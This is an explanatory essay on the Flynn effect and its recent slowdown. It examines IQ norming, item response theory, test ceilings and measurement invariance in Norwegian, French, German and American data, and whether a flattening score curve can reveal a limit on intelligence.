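# Can human data reveal a ceiling on intelligence, or diminishing returns to it?

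## What has slowed, and what could the slowdown mean?

Average scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century, usually by about three IQ points a decade. At that rate, the gain over a hundred years is roughly 30 points, the gap between an average scorer and someone in the top 2 or 3 percent. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who described it systematically in the 1980s, first for the United States and then for fourteen countries.

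Toward the end of the century, the rise in IQ scores slowed. It stopped in several rich countries, and in a few of them average scores began to fall. People may be close to a limit on intelligence, a possibility that Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?* raised when American scores still seemed to be climbing at the old rate. But scores can also level off because a test has too few hard questions to measure further gains, or because a country has already eliminated most childhood malnutrition. To tell these explanations apart, we need to be clear about what an IQ score is.

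### What an IQ score is

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon developed the first widely used intelligence tests in 1905 and 1908, to identify children who needed special education. The IQ scale came a few years later. Today a publisher who brings out a test first gives it to a large sample of the population, the norm group, and works out the mean and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the raw scores. A simple formula then turns anyone's raw score into an IQ:

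IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − norm group's mean) / norm group's standard deviation

The comparison is with people of the same age. Someone with an IQ of 115 stands one standard deviation above the norm group's mean, and in a normal distribution about 84 percent of people fall below that point. The norm group for the WAIS-5, the current edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, consisted of 2,020 Americans aged 16 to 90, according to Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*

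An IQ score therefore shows a person's standing in a population, not an amount of ability in the way that centimetres measure height. The average was 100 in 1950 and is 100 now because publishers reset it with each new set of norms, which removes from the scores any gains the population has made since the last set.

Researchers get around this in two ways, and *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) uses both. One is to give the same people an old and a new edition of a test. If the population has improved since the old edition came out, today's average person scores 100 against the new norm group but above 100 against the old one. Dividing the gap by the years between the two norm groups gives the size of the Flynn effect per year. The other way is to give the same test to successive generations and compare their scores on a fixed scale. New editions usually have new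 questions as well as new norms, so the questions may account for part of a gap between editions. Comparisons across generations can also mislead if the later samples contain different kinds of people.

Raven's Progressive Matrices suits the second method well. The test-taker sees a grid of geometric shapes with one missing and picks the shape that completes the pattern. Polytechnique Insights' *Declining global IQ* notes that the test has not changed since 1936 and needs no vocabulary that could go out of date. In a meta-analysis covered by Government Executive (2015), the average share of correct answers on such non-verbal tests rose from under half in 1950 to near 70 percent in 2014.

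Old norms also matter in court. The US Supreme Court has barred the execution of people with an intellectual disability, and some states draw the line at an IQ of 75. Experts assessing a defendant subtract 0.3 points for every year the norms are out of date. Winter and colleagues describe a man on death row, whom they call Jerome D., who scored 80 in 2024 on norms more than sixteen years old. The standard deduction lowered his score to 75, low enough for a diagnosis. A deduction based on the slower rate of improvement that recent American data suggest would have lowered it only to 78, which is too high.

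A full IQ test consists of several subtests. Some draw on fluid ability, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems with little prior knowledge (Raven's matrices are the classic case). Others draw on crystallized ability, which is acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary. People who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the rest, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. The statistical factor that captures what the subtests have in common is the general factor, or *g*, and a subtest's *g*-loading is how strongly it is related to that factor. Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025), in *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, compare *g* to all-round ability in the decathlon. Good sprinters tend to be good jumpers, so a total score makes sense. But an athlete who trains mainly for the javelin can raise that total for a while without getting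 better at the other nine events.

Giangrande and colleagues tested whether the Flynn effect was purely a rise in *g*, in which case each subtest would have gained in proportion to its loading on *g*. They studied 1,187 children from the Louisville Twin Study, who took three successive editions of the Wechsler children's test between 1957 and 1999. A general factor rose by 3.1 points a decade across birth cohorts, but eight of the eleven subtests gained noticeably more or less than their loadings predicted. Visual puzzles gained more than predicted, and vocabulary gained less.

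Some psychologists call such gains "hollow" because people have become better at certain subtests without becoming more intelligent. Giangrande and colleagues reject the word because they see *g* as a useful summary of correlations that should not be equated with intelligence. They add that the harm from iodine deficiency doesn't track *g* exactly either, yet nobody dismisses it as insignificant. This reply seems right as a defence of the gains, but it also complicates any talk of a ceiling. Different skills improved at different speeds and slowed at different times, so there was never a single quantity that rose and then stopped.

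### The record

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) is still the standard survey. It combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Full-scale IQ, the score on a whole battery of tests, rose by 0.28 points a year. Fluid scores rose by 0.41 points a year, spatial scores by 0.30 and crystallized scores by 0.21. Adults gained more than children on fluid and spatial tests.

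The pace of gains varied considerably within those averages. Full-scale scores rose by only 0.8 points a decade early in the century, by 7.2 in the 1920s and early 1930s, and by 2.1 from 1935 to 1947. The rate then recovered to 3.0 points a decade and stayed there until 1976, after which it eased to 2.3. So the recent slowdown is not the first. The earlier one, which took in the Second World War, did not mark the approach of a limit, since gains sped up again within a few years.

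The late slowdown looks sharper within particular abilities. Fluid gains roughly halved after 1985, from 0.43 points a year to 0.22. Crystallized gains almost vanished, averaging 0.04 points a year from 1987 to 2011, compared with 0.30 in the preceding quarter-century. Pietschnig and Voracek thought this might foreshadow an end to the gains and perhaps a reversal. But Flynn told Scientific American around 2012 that gains in America were "humming right along at the old rate".

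A group at the University of Vienna, where both men have worked, has since extended the survey to 2025. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a conference abstract, draws on more than 3,000 score changes from over two million people and divides ability much more finely, into more than thirty categories. Scores changed by between −0.11 and +0.30 points a year, depending on the category. According to the abstract, many of the tests lacked measurement invariance, meaning that they did not relate to ability in the same way in every generation, and this limits what anyone can conclude from the trends. The problem matters for the narrow categories because a few dated questions could produce a small change in scores.

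The largest recent source on American adults is an online survey. Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023), in *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*, analysed short ability tests that 394,378 people took on a free personality website between 2006 and 2018. They compared people of the same age in different years, for each age from 18 to 60. Matrix reasoning scores fell by an average of 0.009 standard deviations a year, and letter and number series scores by 0.012. Verbal reasoning scores stayed flat. Scores on three-dimensional rotation, in which test-takers pick out the same cube turned another way, rose by 0.030 standard deviations a year, though that figure covers only 2011 to 2018 and 303,540 people.

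These changes are small. Dworak and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.02 standard deviations a year for a Flynn effect or a reversal (a fall in average scores), and of the averages just given, only the one for rotation reached it. Scores fell most clearly among people aged 18 to 22 and those without a four-year degree.

The sample is a weak point because people found the website for themselves, and how they found it changed. Early participants often came through instructors and academic sites, while later ones came through social media and the press. If the visitors shifted from psychology students toward the general public, scores could fall while the country's ability stayed the same. Adjusting for education made the fall in overall scores steeper, but education is a rough proxy for who chooses to take an online personality test. Visitors who came to learn about their temperament may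 also have stopped trying on the puzzles. Dworak and colleagues consider this possibility, but point out that it fits badly with the rise in scores on rotation, the hardest set of questions. Dworak has also cautioned, in Northwestern University's *Americans' IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023), that lower scores need not mean lower mental ability, since people may have become worse at taking such tests.

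The WAIS-5 provides a check by the other method. The publisher gave both the new edition and its predecessor, the WAIS-IV, to 186 people aged 16 to 90, in alternating order. They averaged 101.6 on the old norms and 99.7 on the new ones. That gap of 1.9 points built up over about a decade and a half, which Winter and colleagues convert to 1.2 points a decade. The same comparison between the previous two editions had shown 2.6 to 2.8 points a decade. A second group, 98 sixteen-year-olds who took the WAIS-5 and the children's test, also showed 1.2 points a decade.

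The result is probably not due to chance, even with so small a group. The two editions correlate at 0.92, so one person's scores on them usually differ by only a few points, and a rough calculation puts the sampling error of the average gap at about half a point. At the old rate, the gap should have been well over four points. A change in the test itself is harder to dismiss. The full-scale score now uses seven subtests instead of ten, and working memory and processing speed make up under 29 percent of it, down from 40 percent. Gains have differed between subtests, so a different mix can produce a different Flynn effect in the same population. Winter and colleagues concede that this may explain part of the decline. Their data also include nobody under 16, and a pandemic occurred between the two sets of norms.

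The table gives the main figures in IQ points per decade. Figures from the online survey are converted at 15 points per standard deviation.

| Source | Ability | Period | Points a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschnig and Voracek | Full-scale | 1947–1976 | +3.0 |
| | Full-scale | 1976–2013 | +2.3 |
| | Fluid | 1952–1985 | +4.3 |
| | Fluid | 1985–2013 | +2.2 |
| | Crystallized | 1962–1987 | +3.0 |
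| | Crystallized | 1987–2011 | +0.4 |
| Dworak and colleagues | Matrix reasoning | 2006–2018 | −1.4 |
| | Verbal reasoning | 2006–2018 | +0.3 |
| | 3D rotation | 2011–2018 | +4.5 |
| Winter and colleagues | Full-scale (WAIS) | 2008–2023 | +1.2 |

Reports of outright falls in IQ scores come mostly from Europe, and the best known are based on Norway's records of military conscripts. Dworak and colleagues cite a review of nine studies that found falls of 0.4 to 4.3 points a decade. Some of these reports have not held up. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024) describe a French example in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*. Scores in France seemed to fall by almost four points between 1999 and 2009, but the fall disappeared when other researchers examined the individual questions and found that some had worked differently for the 1999 and 2009 groups.

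### Where scores are still rising

Much of the world shows no sign of a plateau. *Seventy years, 1000 samples, and 300,000 SPM scores* (Wongupparaj et al., 2023) gathered results on Raven's matrices from 72 countries between 1948 and 2020. Winter and colleagues report that the gains averaged 0.22 points a year and were largest in middle-income countries. Poorer countries started lower and have risen faster. The most extreme case is Embu, a district in rural Kenya. *IQ on the Rise* found that children tested there in 1998 did far better than those tested in 1984, especially on Raven's matrices. Pietschnig and Voracek put the gain there at about 1.8 points a year, several times the highest rate that most rich countries have recorded.

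A country's wealth alone does not tell us whether its scores are still rising, though. Andrzejewski and colleagues analysed data from 1,392 people in Austria, a rich country, and found that scores rose on every part of one test battery between 2005 and 2018. The gains ranged from about 3 to nearly 14 IQ points, but the exact sizes are doubtful because the 2005 sample did not match the population on age and sex. In neighbouring Germany, school students became worse at reasoning with figures between 2012 and 2022, according to *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*. The two studies used different tests and age groups, so they do not contradict each other, but they make it hard to speak of one trend for rich countries, or even for two neighbours that share a language.

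Some skills have also kept improving while others have stalled. *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?*, a meta-analysis of 287 samples from 32 countries, found that performance on a standard attention test improved between 1990 and 2021. Oberleiter and colleagues found gains on all twelve subtests among Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers recruited between 1992 and 2007. Those recruits had passed a demanding selection and already scored half a standard deviation above the population average. The result is suggestive at most, because there were only 204 recruits, spread over many years. Three of the subtests continued to 2016, and by then scores on one of them, verbal analogies, had started to fall.

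### Where in the chain a slowdown can arise

Living conditions, such as food, health and schooling, affect underlying ability, which tests are meant to measure. Ability in turn affects test scores and, separately, what people achieve outside the testing room, which tests do not record.

Each link can fail. The link between ability and test scores is weaker than it looks, as a calculation in Scientific American shows. Projecting the Flynn effect backwards gives the average Briton of 1900 an IQ of around 70 by the norms of 1990. The psychologist David Hambrick points out the absurd implication that such a person could not have followed the rules of cricket. Flynn's explanation was that modern life trains people in abstract classification. Asked what an apple and an orange have in common, a test-taker earns more for "both are fruit" than for "both are edible", and an able person may not be in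 the habit of giving the first answer. People also now guess more readily on multiple-choice questions, and Pietschnig and Voracek cite direct evidence that this contributed to the gains.

Achievement is also only loosely tied to ability. Researchers have cited younger chess champions and growing numbers of patents and scientific articles as real-world signs of rising intelligence. But the number of patents also depends on legal incentives and how many people work in research, so it could grow while ability stayed the same or level off while ability rose.

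Leaving achievement aside, one can write the yearly change in scores as a product of three terms:

change in score per year = (score per unit of ability) × (ability per unit of better conditions) × (improvement in conditions per year)

This is a simplification, because there are many conditions and several abilities, and able people in turn change the conditions in which the next generation grows up. Flynn compared this to cars and roads, where improvements in one gave engineers a reason to improve the other. But if any of the three terms in the product drops to zero, scores stop rising, and you can't tell from the flat scores alone which term is responsible.

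A test ceiling occurs when a test has too few hard questions, so more able people no longer score higher and the term for score per unit of ability drops to zero. Evidence for a ceiling would include scores that bunch near the maximum and a rise that resumes once harder questions are added. The American data do not fit this pattern. Scores rose on rotation, the hardest part of the online test. Matrix scores fell, and a ceiling can stop scores from rising but cannot lower them. Winter and colleagues also cite a study of more than 10,000 adolescents by Platt and colleagues (2019), in which scores rose among the most able and fell among the least able. A shortage of hard questions would have held back the most able first. A ceiling may still matter on older tests in countries where most people now answer most of the questions correctly, and tests can become outdated in other ways, as the French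 case shows.

Scores may also stop rising because a cause is exhausted, which happens further back in the chain. Once nobody in a country lacks iodine, more iodine raises nobody's ability. The same may hold for other improvements in nutrition and medical care. Oberleiter and colleagues suggest that the factors that raised scores may have already had most of their possible effect, and note that Finland and Denmark, among the first countries to report falling scores, are also among the richest. Comparing places at different stages would test this explanation. Gains should fade first where the improvement was complete first, and continue among people who still lack it. The broad contrast between rich and poor countries fits this pattern, but Austria fits less well. Exhaustion alone also doesn't explain falling scores, because a cause that has run out leaves scores level. Andrzejewski and colleagues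 accept it as a possible explanation of stagnation and say that the causes of a fall are less clear. A related possibility is that a cause still works but has stopped improving, as when the average length of schooling levels off. The third term in the product is then zero, and more schooling would raise scores again.

A limit of the human brain is a much stronger claim than the exhaustion of one cause or a handful of them. It means that no change in conditions, alone or in combination, would raise ability any further, including changes that nobody has tried. Average scores are poor evidence for it. About 16 percent of people score above 115 and about 2 percent above 130, so if the average stalls at 100, the ceiling for human brains must be higher than that. Most people in rich countries might have come close to what their own genes allow under good conditions. That is a narrower claim, but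 it would also need evidence about brains and genes: what limits brain size, energy supply or signal speed, and whether people who already have every known advantage can still gain.

The broadest claim is that no mind, however it is built, can exceed a certain level of intelligence. Human data offer almost no evidence for or against this, because every score comes from one species, with brains of much the same size and design. Supporting the claim would require either a theoretical argument, such as a proof that better reasoning cannot improve results beyond some point, or evidence from minds built differently from ours, including machines.

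Some of these readings imply others, but the reverse does not hold. If human brains had reached their limit, every cause of improvement would look exhausted. But every known cause could be exhausted while the brain still had plenty of room to improve, just as a plant that has all the water it can use may still grow faster with more light. Similarly, any limit on intelligence itself would apply to human brains, but a limit set by the size of the skull or the energy that food supplies would not apply to an intelligence without those constraints. A test ceiling is compatible with all of these possibilities because it can hide whether ability is rising, level or falling.

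The IQ scale is also poorly suited to finding an upper limit, because its units come from the spread of human scores and lose their meaning where there are no humans to compare. An IQ of 200 is 6.7 standard deviations above the mean, and in a normal distribution about one person in 76 billion would score 200 or higher. Only about 8 billion people are alive, so no test publisher could assemble a norm group for that score.

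## Is the slowdown in people or in the tests?

Norway's military test data are unusually good for answering this question. The armed forces introduced a test with three parts in 1954, and nearly every young man took it for about half a century. One part resembles Raven's matrices, one asks for words of similar meaning, and one is arithmetic. Average scores rose until 1993 and then fell. The men tested in 1993 and 2008 faced largely the same questions, so changes in content are a much smaller concern than when comparing two editions of a Wechsler test.

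The armed forces updated the arithmetic questions in the mid-1960s, switched that subtest to multiple choice in the 1990s, and moved the test to computers in 2011 (Wahlkrantz and Melin, 2026, *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*). The switch to multiple choice happened close to the turning point, but it should have helped people who guess, so it is unlikely to have caused the lower scores.

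Even identical questions can give a misleading trend. They may be too easy to show further gains, or they may become harder or easier over the years for reasons unrelated to ability.

### How a test runs out of hard questions

Psychologists study both problems with item response theory, a family of models that predict how likely a given person is to answer a given question correctly. The simplest is the Rasch model, which puts people's ability and the difficulty of questions on one scale:

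chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50 percent chance of getting it right. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 percent, two raise it to 88 percent, and three to 95 percent. The gains shrink because the chance can't exceed 100 percent.

Suppose a test has 20 easy questions (difficulty −2), eight medium ones (0) and two hard ones (+2). Someone with an ability of 0 has an 88.1% chance of getting each easy question right, a 50% chance for each medium one and an 11.9% chance for each hard one, so their expected score is 20 × 0.881 + 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.119 = 21.9. The table gives expected scores for higher abilities, and then for a longer version of the test with ten very hard questions (difficulty +3) added.

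| Ability | Expected score, 30 questions | Expected score, 40 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.9 | 22.3 |
| 1 | 25.4 | 26.6 |
| 2 | 27.7 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 33.9 |

On the short test, the first unit of ability adds more than three and a half correct answers and the third adds just over one. If each row were a generation, scores would appear to approach a plateau even though ability rose by the same amount every time. Scores on an AI benchmark flatten in much the same way once models solve most of its questions. On the longer test, each unit adds about four correct answers and the plateau largely disappears. A real generation contains people of many abilities, which makes the flattening more gradual but does not remove it.

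Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson (2024), in *Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test*, found a similar shortage of hard questions in Norway. They analysed the answers of 113,671 people, about a third of them women, who took the 36 matrix questions between 2011 and 2017. They dropped the first ten questions because nearly everyone got them right. At least 86 percent of people answered another 15 correctly. The test therefore relies mostly on the other eleven questions to separate average people from able ones, and the last of those is close to useless. Only 6 or 7 percent got it right, when blind guessing among six to eight options would succeed at least 12 percent of the time. Many people probably never reached it within the 20-minute limit.

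The test included easy questions because the armed forces wanted a matrix test that would pick out weak candidates. When they tried out an early version with 24 questions in 1950, the scores had only a mild skew of −0.5. (A negative skew means that most people score toward the top, with a tail of low scorers.) By 2011–2017, the test had become much too easy for the people taking it, and the skew was between −1.3 and −1.5.

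A question measures ability most precisely for people who have an even chance of getting it right. Item response theory adds up what each question contributes to get the test information, a measure of the whole test's precision. For the Norwegian matrices, Helland-Riise and colleagues found that test information peaks a little more than two units below average ability and has dropped by about half at the average. In IQ points, the standard error of one person's result is about 7 near the peak, 9 or 10 at the average, and 10 to 12 for people moderately above it. This weakens a well-known use of the data in a 2018 article by James Flynn and Michael Shayer, who were particularly interested in what was happening at the top. They separated high from low scorers at 30 correct answers, but the margin of error at that score extends almost down to the average.

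A test that is imprecise for able people is usually also insensitive to their progress, so it can understate gains in a national average. Imprecision alone would not distort the average, because errors in individual scores tend to cancel out across thousands of people. In the Rasch model, precision and sensitivity are mathematically linked, because the test's information at a given ability equals the number of extra correct answers expected per unit of additional ability. Researchers have usually converted the Norwegian raw scores into IQ points with a linear formula based on 1954 norms. The formula gives every extra correct answer the same value, so the compression of high scores carries over into the IQ figures.

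The shortage of hard questions probably exaggerates the flattening of the matrix scores, but it is unlikely to have caused it. Few people come near a perfect score. The men tested in 2011–2017 averaged 28.6 out of 36, and only about one in twenty scored above 33. Given the spread and reliability of their scores, a rough calculation suggests that a three-point rise in everyone's IQ would still add about half a correct answer to the average. That is small but detectable, because the random error in an average over 10,000 men is only a few hundredths of a correct answer. These men were also a selected group with better school grades than their age group as a whole, so the ceiling should have affected the complete cohorts of the 1990s less. If ability in matrix reasoning had kept rising at three points a decade after 1993, the scores should have kept rising slowly.

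A test ceiling can't explain falling scores. On Denmark's conscription test, also in use since the 1950s, fewer than 10 percent of men before 1998 answered more than 85 percent of the questions correctly, according to Wahlkrantz and Melin. That left plenty of room for higher scores, yet results stagnated in the 1990s and fell in the 2000s.

### When the same question becomes harder

But scores can also fall because the questions have become harder. Suppose a vocabulary test from the 1950s asks for a synonym of a word that has since dropped out of use. A young person today may miss it despite having as good a command of language as a grandparent who got it right. This would violate measurement invariance, which requires two people of equal ability to have the same chance of success, whichever generation they belong to. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) examined five tests in *Are intelligence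 tests measurement invariant over time?* and explained that what one can conclude from a gain in scores depends on whether this condition holds.

A few dated questions can distort the results of a test by a surprising amount. On a test of 30 questions that all have a difficulty of 0, a person with an ability of 0 expects to get 15 right. If eight of the questions become harder by one unit, the chance of success on each of those eight falls from 50 to 27 percent, and the expected score drops to about 13.2. Anyone who still assumed the old difficulties would wrongly conclude that ability had fallen by about a quarter of a unit, or 3.7 IQ points if one unit is a standard deviation.

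Researchers detect such drift by comparing how different generations did on each question. A real change in ability shifts the success rates in an orderly way across the whole test. A question breaks this pattern if people now find it harder than earlier people with the same overall ability did, which psychometricians call differential item functioning.

The clearest case is France, where scores appeared to fall by almost four points between 1999 and 2009. Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn attributed the fall to biology, but their sample was just 79 people aged 30 to 63, as Thompson (2015) noted when their article came out. Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021), in *No negative Flynn effect in France*, reanalysed the data and found that scores had fallen only on subtests that rely on cultural knowledge. A second study gave the same result, with performance steady on the other subtests. Gonthier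 and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the questions in the five declining subtests had become significantly harder for people of equal ability. The more a subtest depended on cultural knowledge, the more its scores had fallen, with a correlation of 0.95.

The old test can't show whether the French knew less in 2009 than in 1999, because its questions cover what educated people knew when it was written and nothing that people have since learned instead. But the decline didn't affect reasoning and closely followed the cultural content of the questions, so it doesn't support the idea of a biological deterioration.

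Drift in question difficulty can also hide gains. *Flynn effects are biased by differential item functioning over time* (Gonthier and Grégoire, 2022) examined questions that appear in more than one edition of the Wechsler tests. According to a summary on a test company's forum, verbal questions had grown harder and non-verbal ones easier, and the net effect hid about three IQ points of improvement.

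Culture can therefore affect non-verbal questions too, although psychologists long regarded them as nearly free of it. *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests* (Fox and Mitchum, 2013) proposes that recent generations have learned to solve analogies by asking what role each shape plays in the pattern, instead of matching shapes by how they look. If this habit caused part of the rise in scores on matrices, the gains would slow once most people had acquired it, whether or not their ability could still grow.

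### What moved in Norway

With three subtests instead of single questions, researchers test invariance one level up. They treat each subtest score as the sum of three parts:

subtest score = intercept + loading × *g* + a part specific to the subtest

A subtest's intercept is the expected score for someone of average *g*, and its loading is how much the expected score rises as *g* increases. If loadings differ between generations, the subtest's relation to *g* has changed. If intercepts differ, people with the same *g* can expect different scores depending on when they were born. Researchers can read a change in average scores as a change in *g* only when both stay the same.

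*Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) applied this to the Norwegian conscripts with two kinds of model. One fits the equation to several generations at once and checks whether the same loadings and intercepts work for all of them. The other lets time affect a subtest through *g* or directly. If all change went through *g*, the three subtests would rise and fall together, each in proportion to its loading.

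The three subtests did not rise and fall together. Matrices accounted for most of the rise to 1993, while words and arithmetic accounted for most of the later fall. Nordmo and colleagues conclude that neither the rise nor the fall reflects a change in *g*. RiotIQ, in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, describes charts in which matrix scores held steady after 1993 while the other two declined, with arithmetic ending below its 1957 level. According to *The Demise of the Flynn Effect*, Cremieux's blog post about the same study, the loadings shifted over the years, and the model's fit was unacceptable whenever the researchers required equal intercepts.

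The suggested reasons are that some words in the synonym test have gone out of use and that Norwegian schools have moved from calculation by hand toward mathematical concepts. The time limit makes the vocabulary problem worse. Test-takers have six minutes for 54 questions, or less than seven seconds each, so an unfamiliar word can use up time as well as lose them a mark. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) showed the same rise and fall among brothers, but a younger brother takes the test later, when it is more dated, so the comparison can't rule out the test as a cause.

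An obsolete word makes the test worse at measuring vocabulary. But if young men really have become worse at calculating by hand, the arithmetic test has measured a real loss, even if *g* is unchanged. Both cases appear as a lower intercept, so the statistical model can't distinguish them. Cremieux concludes from the study that the Flynn effect is essentially a methodological phenomenon, which goes too far. Failed invariance makes the total score an unreliable guide to changes in general ability, but particular abilities may still have changed, and Wahlkrantz and Melin add that general ability may have declined too.

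The model also has only three subtests, and to estimate a change in *g* it needs at least one whose relation to *g* stayed the same throughout. If that subtest is assumed to be the matrices, *g* rose for decades and then levelled off. If it is assumed to be arithmetic, *g* is now lower than in 1957. If no subtest is assumed to meet that condition, the model can't estimate a change in *g* at all. So the Norwegian data are poor evidence that general ability fell, but they aren't strong evidence that it stayed constant either.

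More subtests help, and Giangrande and colleagues used eleven in their study of children in Louisville. Their model also separates a change in *g* from direct effects on single subtests. Vocabulary scores rose more slowly than the subtest's loading on *g* implied, by 3.25 IQ points a decade. Scores on coding, a timed task of copying symbols, and picture arrangement, in which children put scenes into a logical order, each rose faster than expected by about the same amount. These gaps are as large as the Flynn effect itself, and they arose while overall scores were still rising at the usual rate.

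That makes it hard to treat only the rise or only the fall in Norwegian scores as a real change in intelligence. If an uneven pattern across subtests shows that the later fall was not a fall in intelligence, then the earlier rise, in Norway or in Louisville, was not simply a rise in intelligence either. Psychologists who think the uneven gains of the twentieth century reflect real improvement should be open to the possibility that uneven falls reflect real losses.

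The American study has weaknesses too. Giangrande and colleagues had no answers to individual questions, so they assumed invariance and could not check it. Their single-factor model also fitted poorly, with a value of about 0.62 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. Scores can also depend on the edition of the test. Twelve- and fifteen-year-olds scored higher on digit span, a test of memory for strings of numbers, when they took a newer edition. If the population had been improving, they should have scored lower, because the newer norms would have been tougher. Giangrande and colleagues suggest that the publisher's new norms may not have fully captured the gains, or that changes in content made the subtest easier.

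### A fall that passed the checks

The best evidence against a purely technical explanation comes from Germany. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* compared three representative samples of 15-year-olds, 19,474 students in all, who took a reasoning test alongside the PISA school assessments. Each of the 16 questions showed a sequence of three geometric figures, and students got a mark only if they chose both of the next two correctly. The questions required no vocabulary or arithmetic, so outdated words and changes in how schools teach calculation could not have lowered the scores.

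The researchers fitted a model that assumed the questions worked the same way in 2012, 2018 and 2022, down to the amount of random variation in the answers. This assumption lowered the model's fit index only from 0.968 to 0.964, well within the usual tolerance of 0.01. Raw scores fell by 5.17 IQ points a decade, and the model's estimate of underlying ability still fell by 4.68, so allowing for the properties of the questions removed only about a tenth of the decline.

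A change in the test's format weakens this result. Students took the test on paper in 2012 and on computers in 2018 and 2022. Estimated ability fell by a quarter of a standard deviation from 2012 to 2018, when the format changed, and by less than a tenth from 2018 to 2022. The researchers argue that the change of format can't be responsible because the test passed the invariance checks. But those checks compare questions with one another, so they can catch a question that has become harder than the others. If working on a screen made all 16 questions harder by the same amount, the success rates would be the same as if the students had become less able, and the model would record a loss of ability.

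PISA results don't affect students' grades, and if the students of 2018 took the test less seriously than those of 2012, that too could have lowered performance similarly on every question. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to randomly assign comparable students to paper or screen and measure how hard they tried.

Still, scores kept falling slightly after the format stopped changing. A switch to computers is also unlikely to have affected every question equally, since some figures are surely easier to study on a screen than others. This kind of reasoning probably did decline among German teenagers, though the size of the decline is uncertain. The checks are not biased towards finding declines, either. In Austria, Andrzejewski and colleagues found rising scores on subtests that passed them.

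### How much of the slowdown measurement can explain

In France, measurement problems explain essentially all of the reported fall. In Norway, they undermine the claim that general ability fell, and the lack of hard matrix questions makes the levelling-off look sharper than it was. But Norwegian men probably became worse at arithmetic on paper, and progress on matrices probably slowed. In Germany, problems with individual questions account for about a tenth of the decline, and the change of format may account for much more. For Denmark, a ceiling on the test is an implausible explanation, but drift in the questions remains possible because the studies that Wahlkrantz and Melin reviewed did not examine the test question by question.

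Old questions are also a less likely explanation in the United States. The older of the two Wechsler editions in the recent comparison had been in use for only about 15 years, so the comparison's smaller gain can't be due to a test that has had too few hard questions since the 1950s.

Measurement problems can explain many of the falls in scores, especially on tests of words and knowledge, and an unknown part of the levelling-off. They are unlikely to explain the whole slowdown, because it also appears on newer tests, on tests where scores could still rise, and on questions that passed invariance checks. To estimate their share more precisely, test publishers could carry some old questions over into each new edition, as Helland-Riise and colleagues recommend, so that researchers can put the old and new editions on one scale. Sweden has gone some way toward this with the conscription test it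 introduced in 2025, which has parallel versions and reports ability on a Rasch scale. Norway could add harder matrices to its existing ones. If young Norwegians then did better than earlier test-takers on the new questions while their scores on the old ones stayed flat, the old test would have failed to register a rise.

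## Can a limit be read from a curve that flattens?

Suppose average test scores followed ability exactly, and a country's scores rose quickly, then slowly, then hardly at all. We could guess from the graph where they would level off, but we could not learn whether ability can go higher than that, even with more years of scores.

### One curve, two explanations

Take an imaginary country whose average score, *t* years after the first test, is

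score = 100 + 20 × (1 − e^(−t/30))

The average starts at 100 and reaches 112.6 after 30 years, 117.3 after 60 and 119.0 after 90. It keeps getting closer to 120 and never passes it.

Perhaps a given improvement in living conditions always adds the same number of points to ability, but conditions improve ever more slowly. Schools, diets and medical care might improve a little over a third as much in the second 30 years as in the first, and about a seventh as much in the third. Or perhaps conditions improve by the same amount every year, but ability is nearing a limit of 120, so each improvement adds fewer points than the one before.

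The two explanations produce exactly the same curve, so larger samples and more frequent tests can't distinguish them. But they predict different results if conditions improve further. Suppose that after 90 years the country improves conditions again by as much as it did in the first 30. If ability responds in proportion, the average rises another 12.6 points, to 131.6. If ability is nearing a limit, the average rises 0.6 points, to 119.6.

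The same problem arises with any real country, where both explanations may be partly true. To separate them, researchers need to plot scores against a measure of the conditions, such as average years of schooling or the share of children who lack iodine, rather than against time. The line will be straight if ability responds in proportion to the conditions, and it will flatten if ability is nearing a limit.

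Even if conditions are known to have improved steadily, the figure of 120 comes from the choice of formula as much as from the scores. The curve 100 + 8 × ln(1 + t/7.8) has no upper limit, yet it stays within one point of the curve that levels off at 120 for the first 60 years.

| Years | Curve with a limit of 120 | Curve with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 30 | 112.6 | 112.6 |
| 60 | 117.3 | 117.3 |
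| 90 | 119.0 | 120.2 |
| 120 | 119.6 | 122.4 |
| 300 | 120.0 | 129.4 |

The 1.2-point gap after 90 years is large compared with the random error in a national average, but small compared with the error that a few outdated questions can cause.

### Ceilings that do not show yet

It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and miss a ceiling that exists. The usual model of growth toward a ceiling is the logistic curve, an S-shape that biologists use for populations with limited food. If *A* is the quantity that grows, *K* its ceiling and *k* its growth rate at the very start, then

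growth per year = k × A × (1 − A/K)

Dividing by *A* gives the relative growth rate, *k* × (1 − *A*/*K*), which falls linearly as *A*/*K* rises. At a tenth of the ceiling, the rate is only 10 percent below *k*. If *k* is 3 percent a year, something that begins at 1 percent of its ceiling takes about 80 years to reach a tenth of it, during which its growth rate falls from 2.97 to 2.70 percent. In slightly noisy data, this would look like exponential growth with no ceiling.

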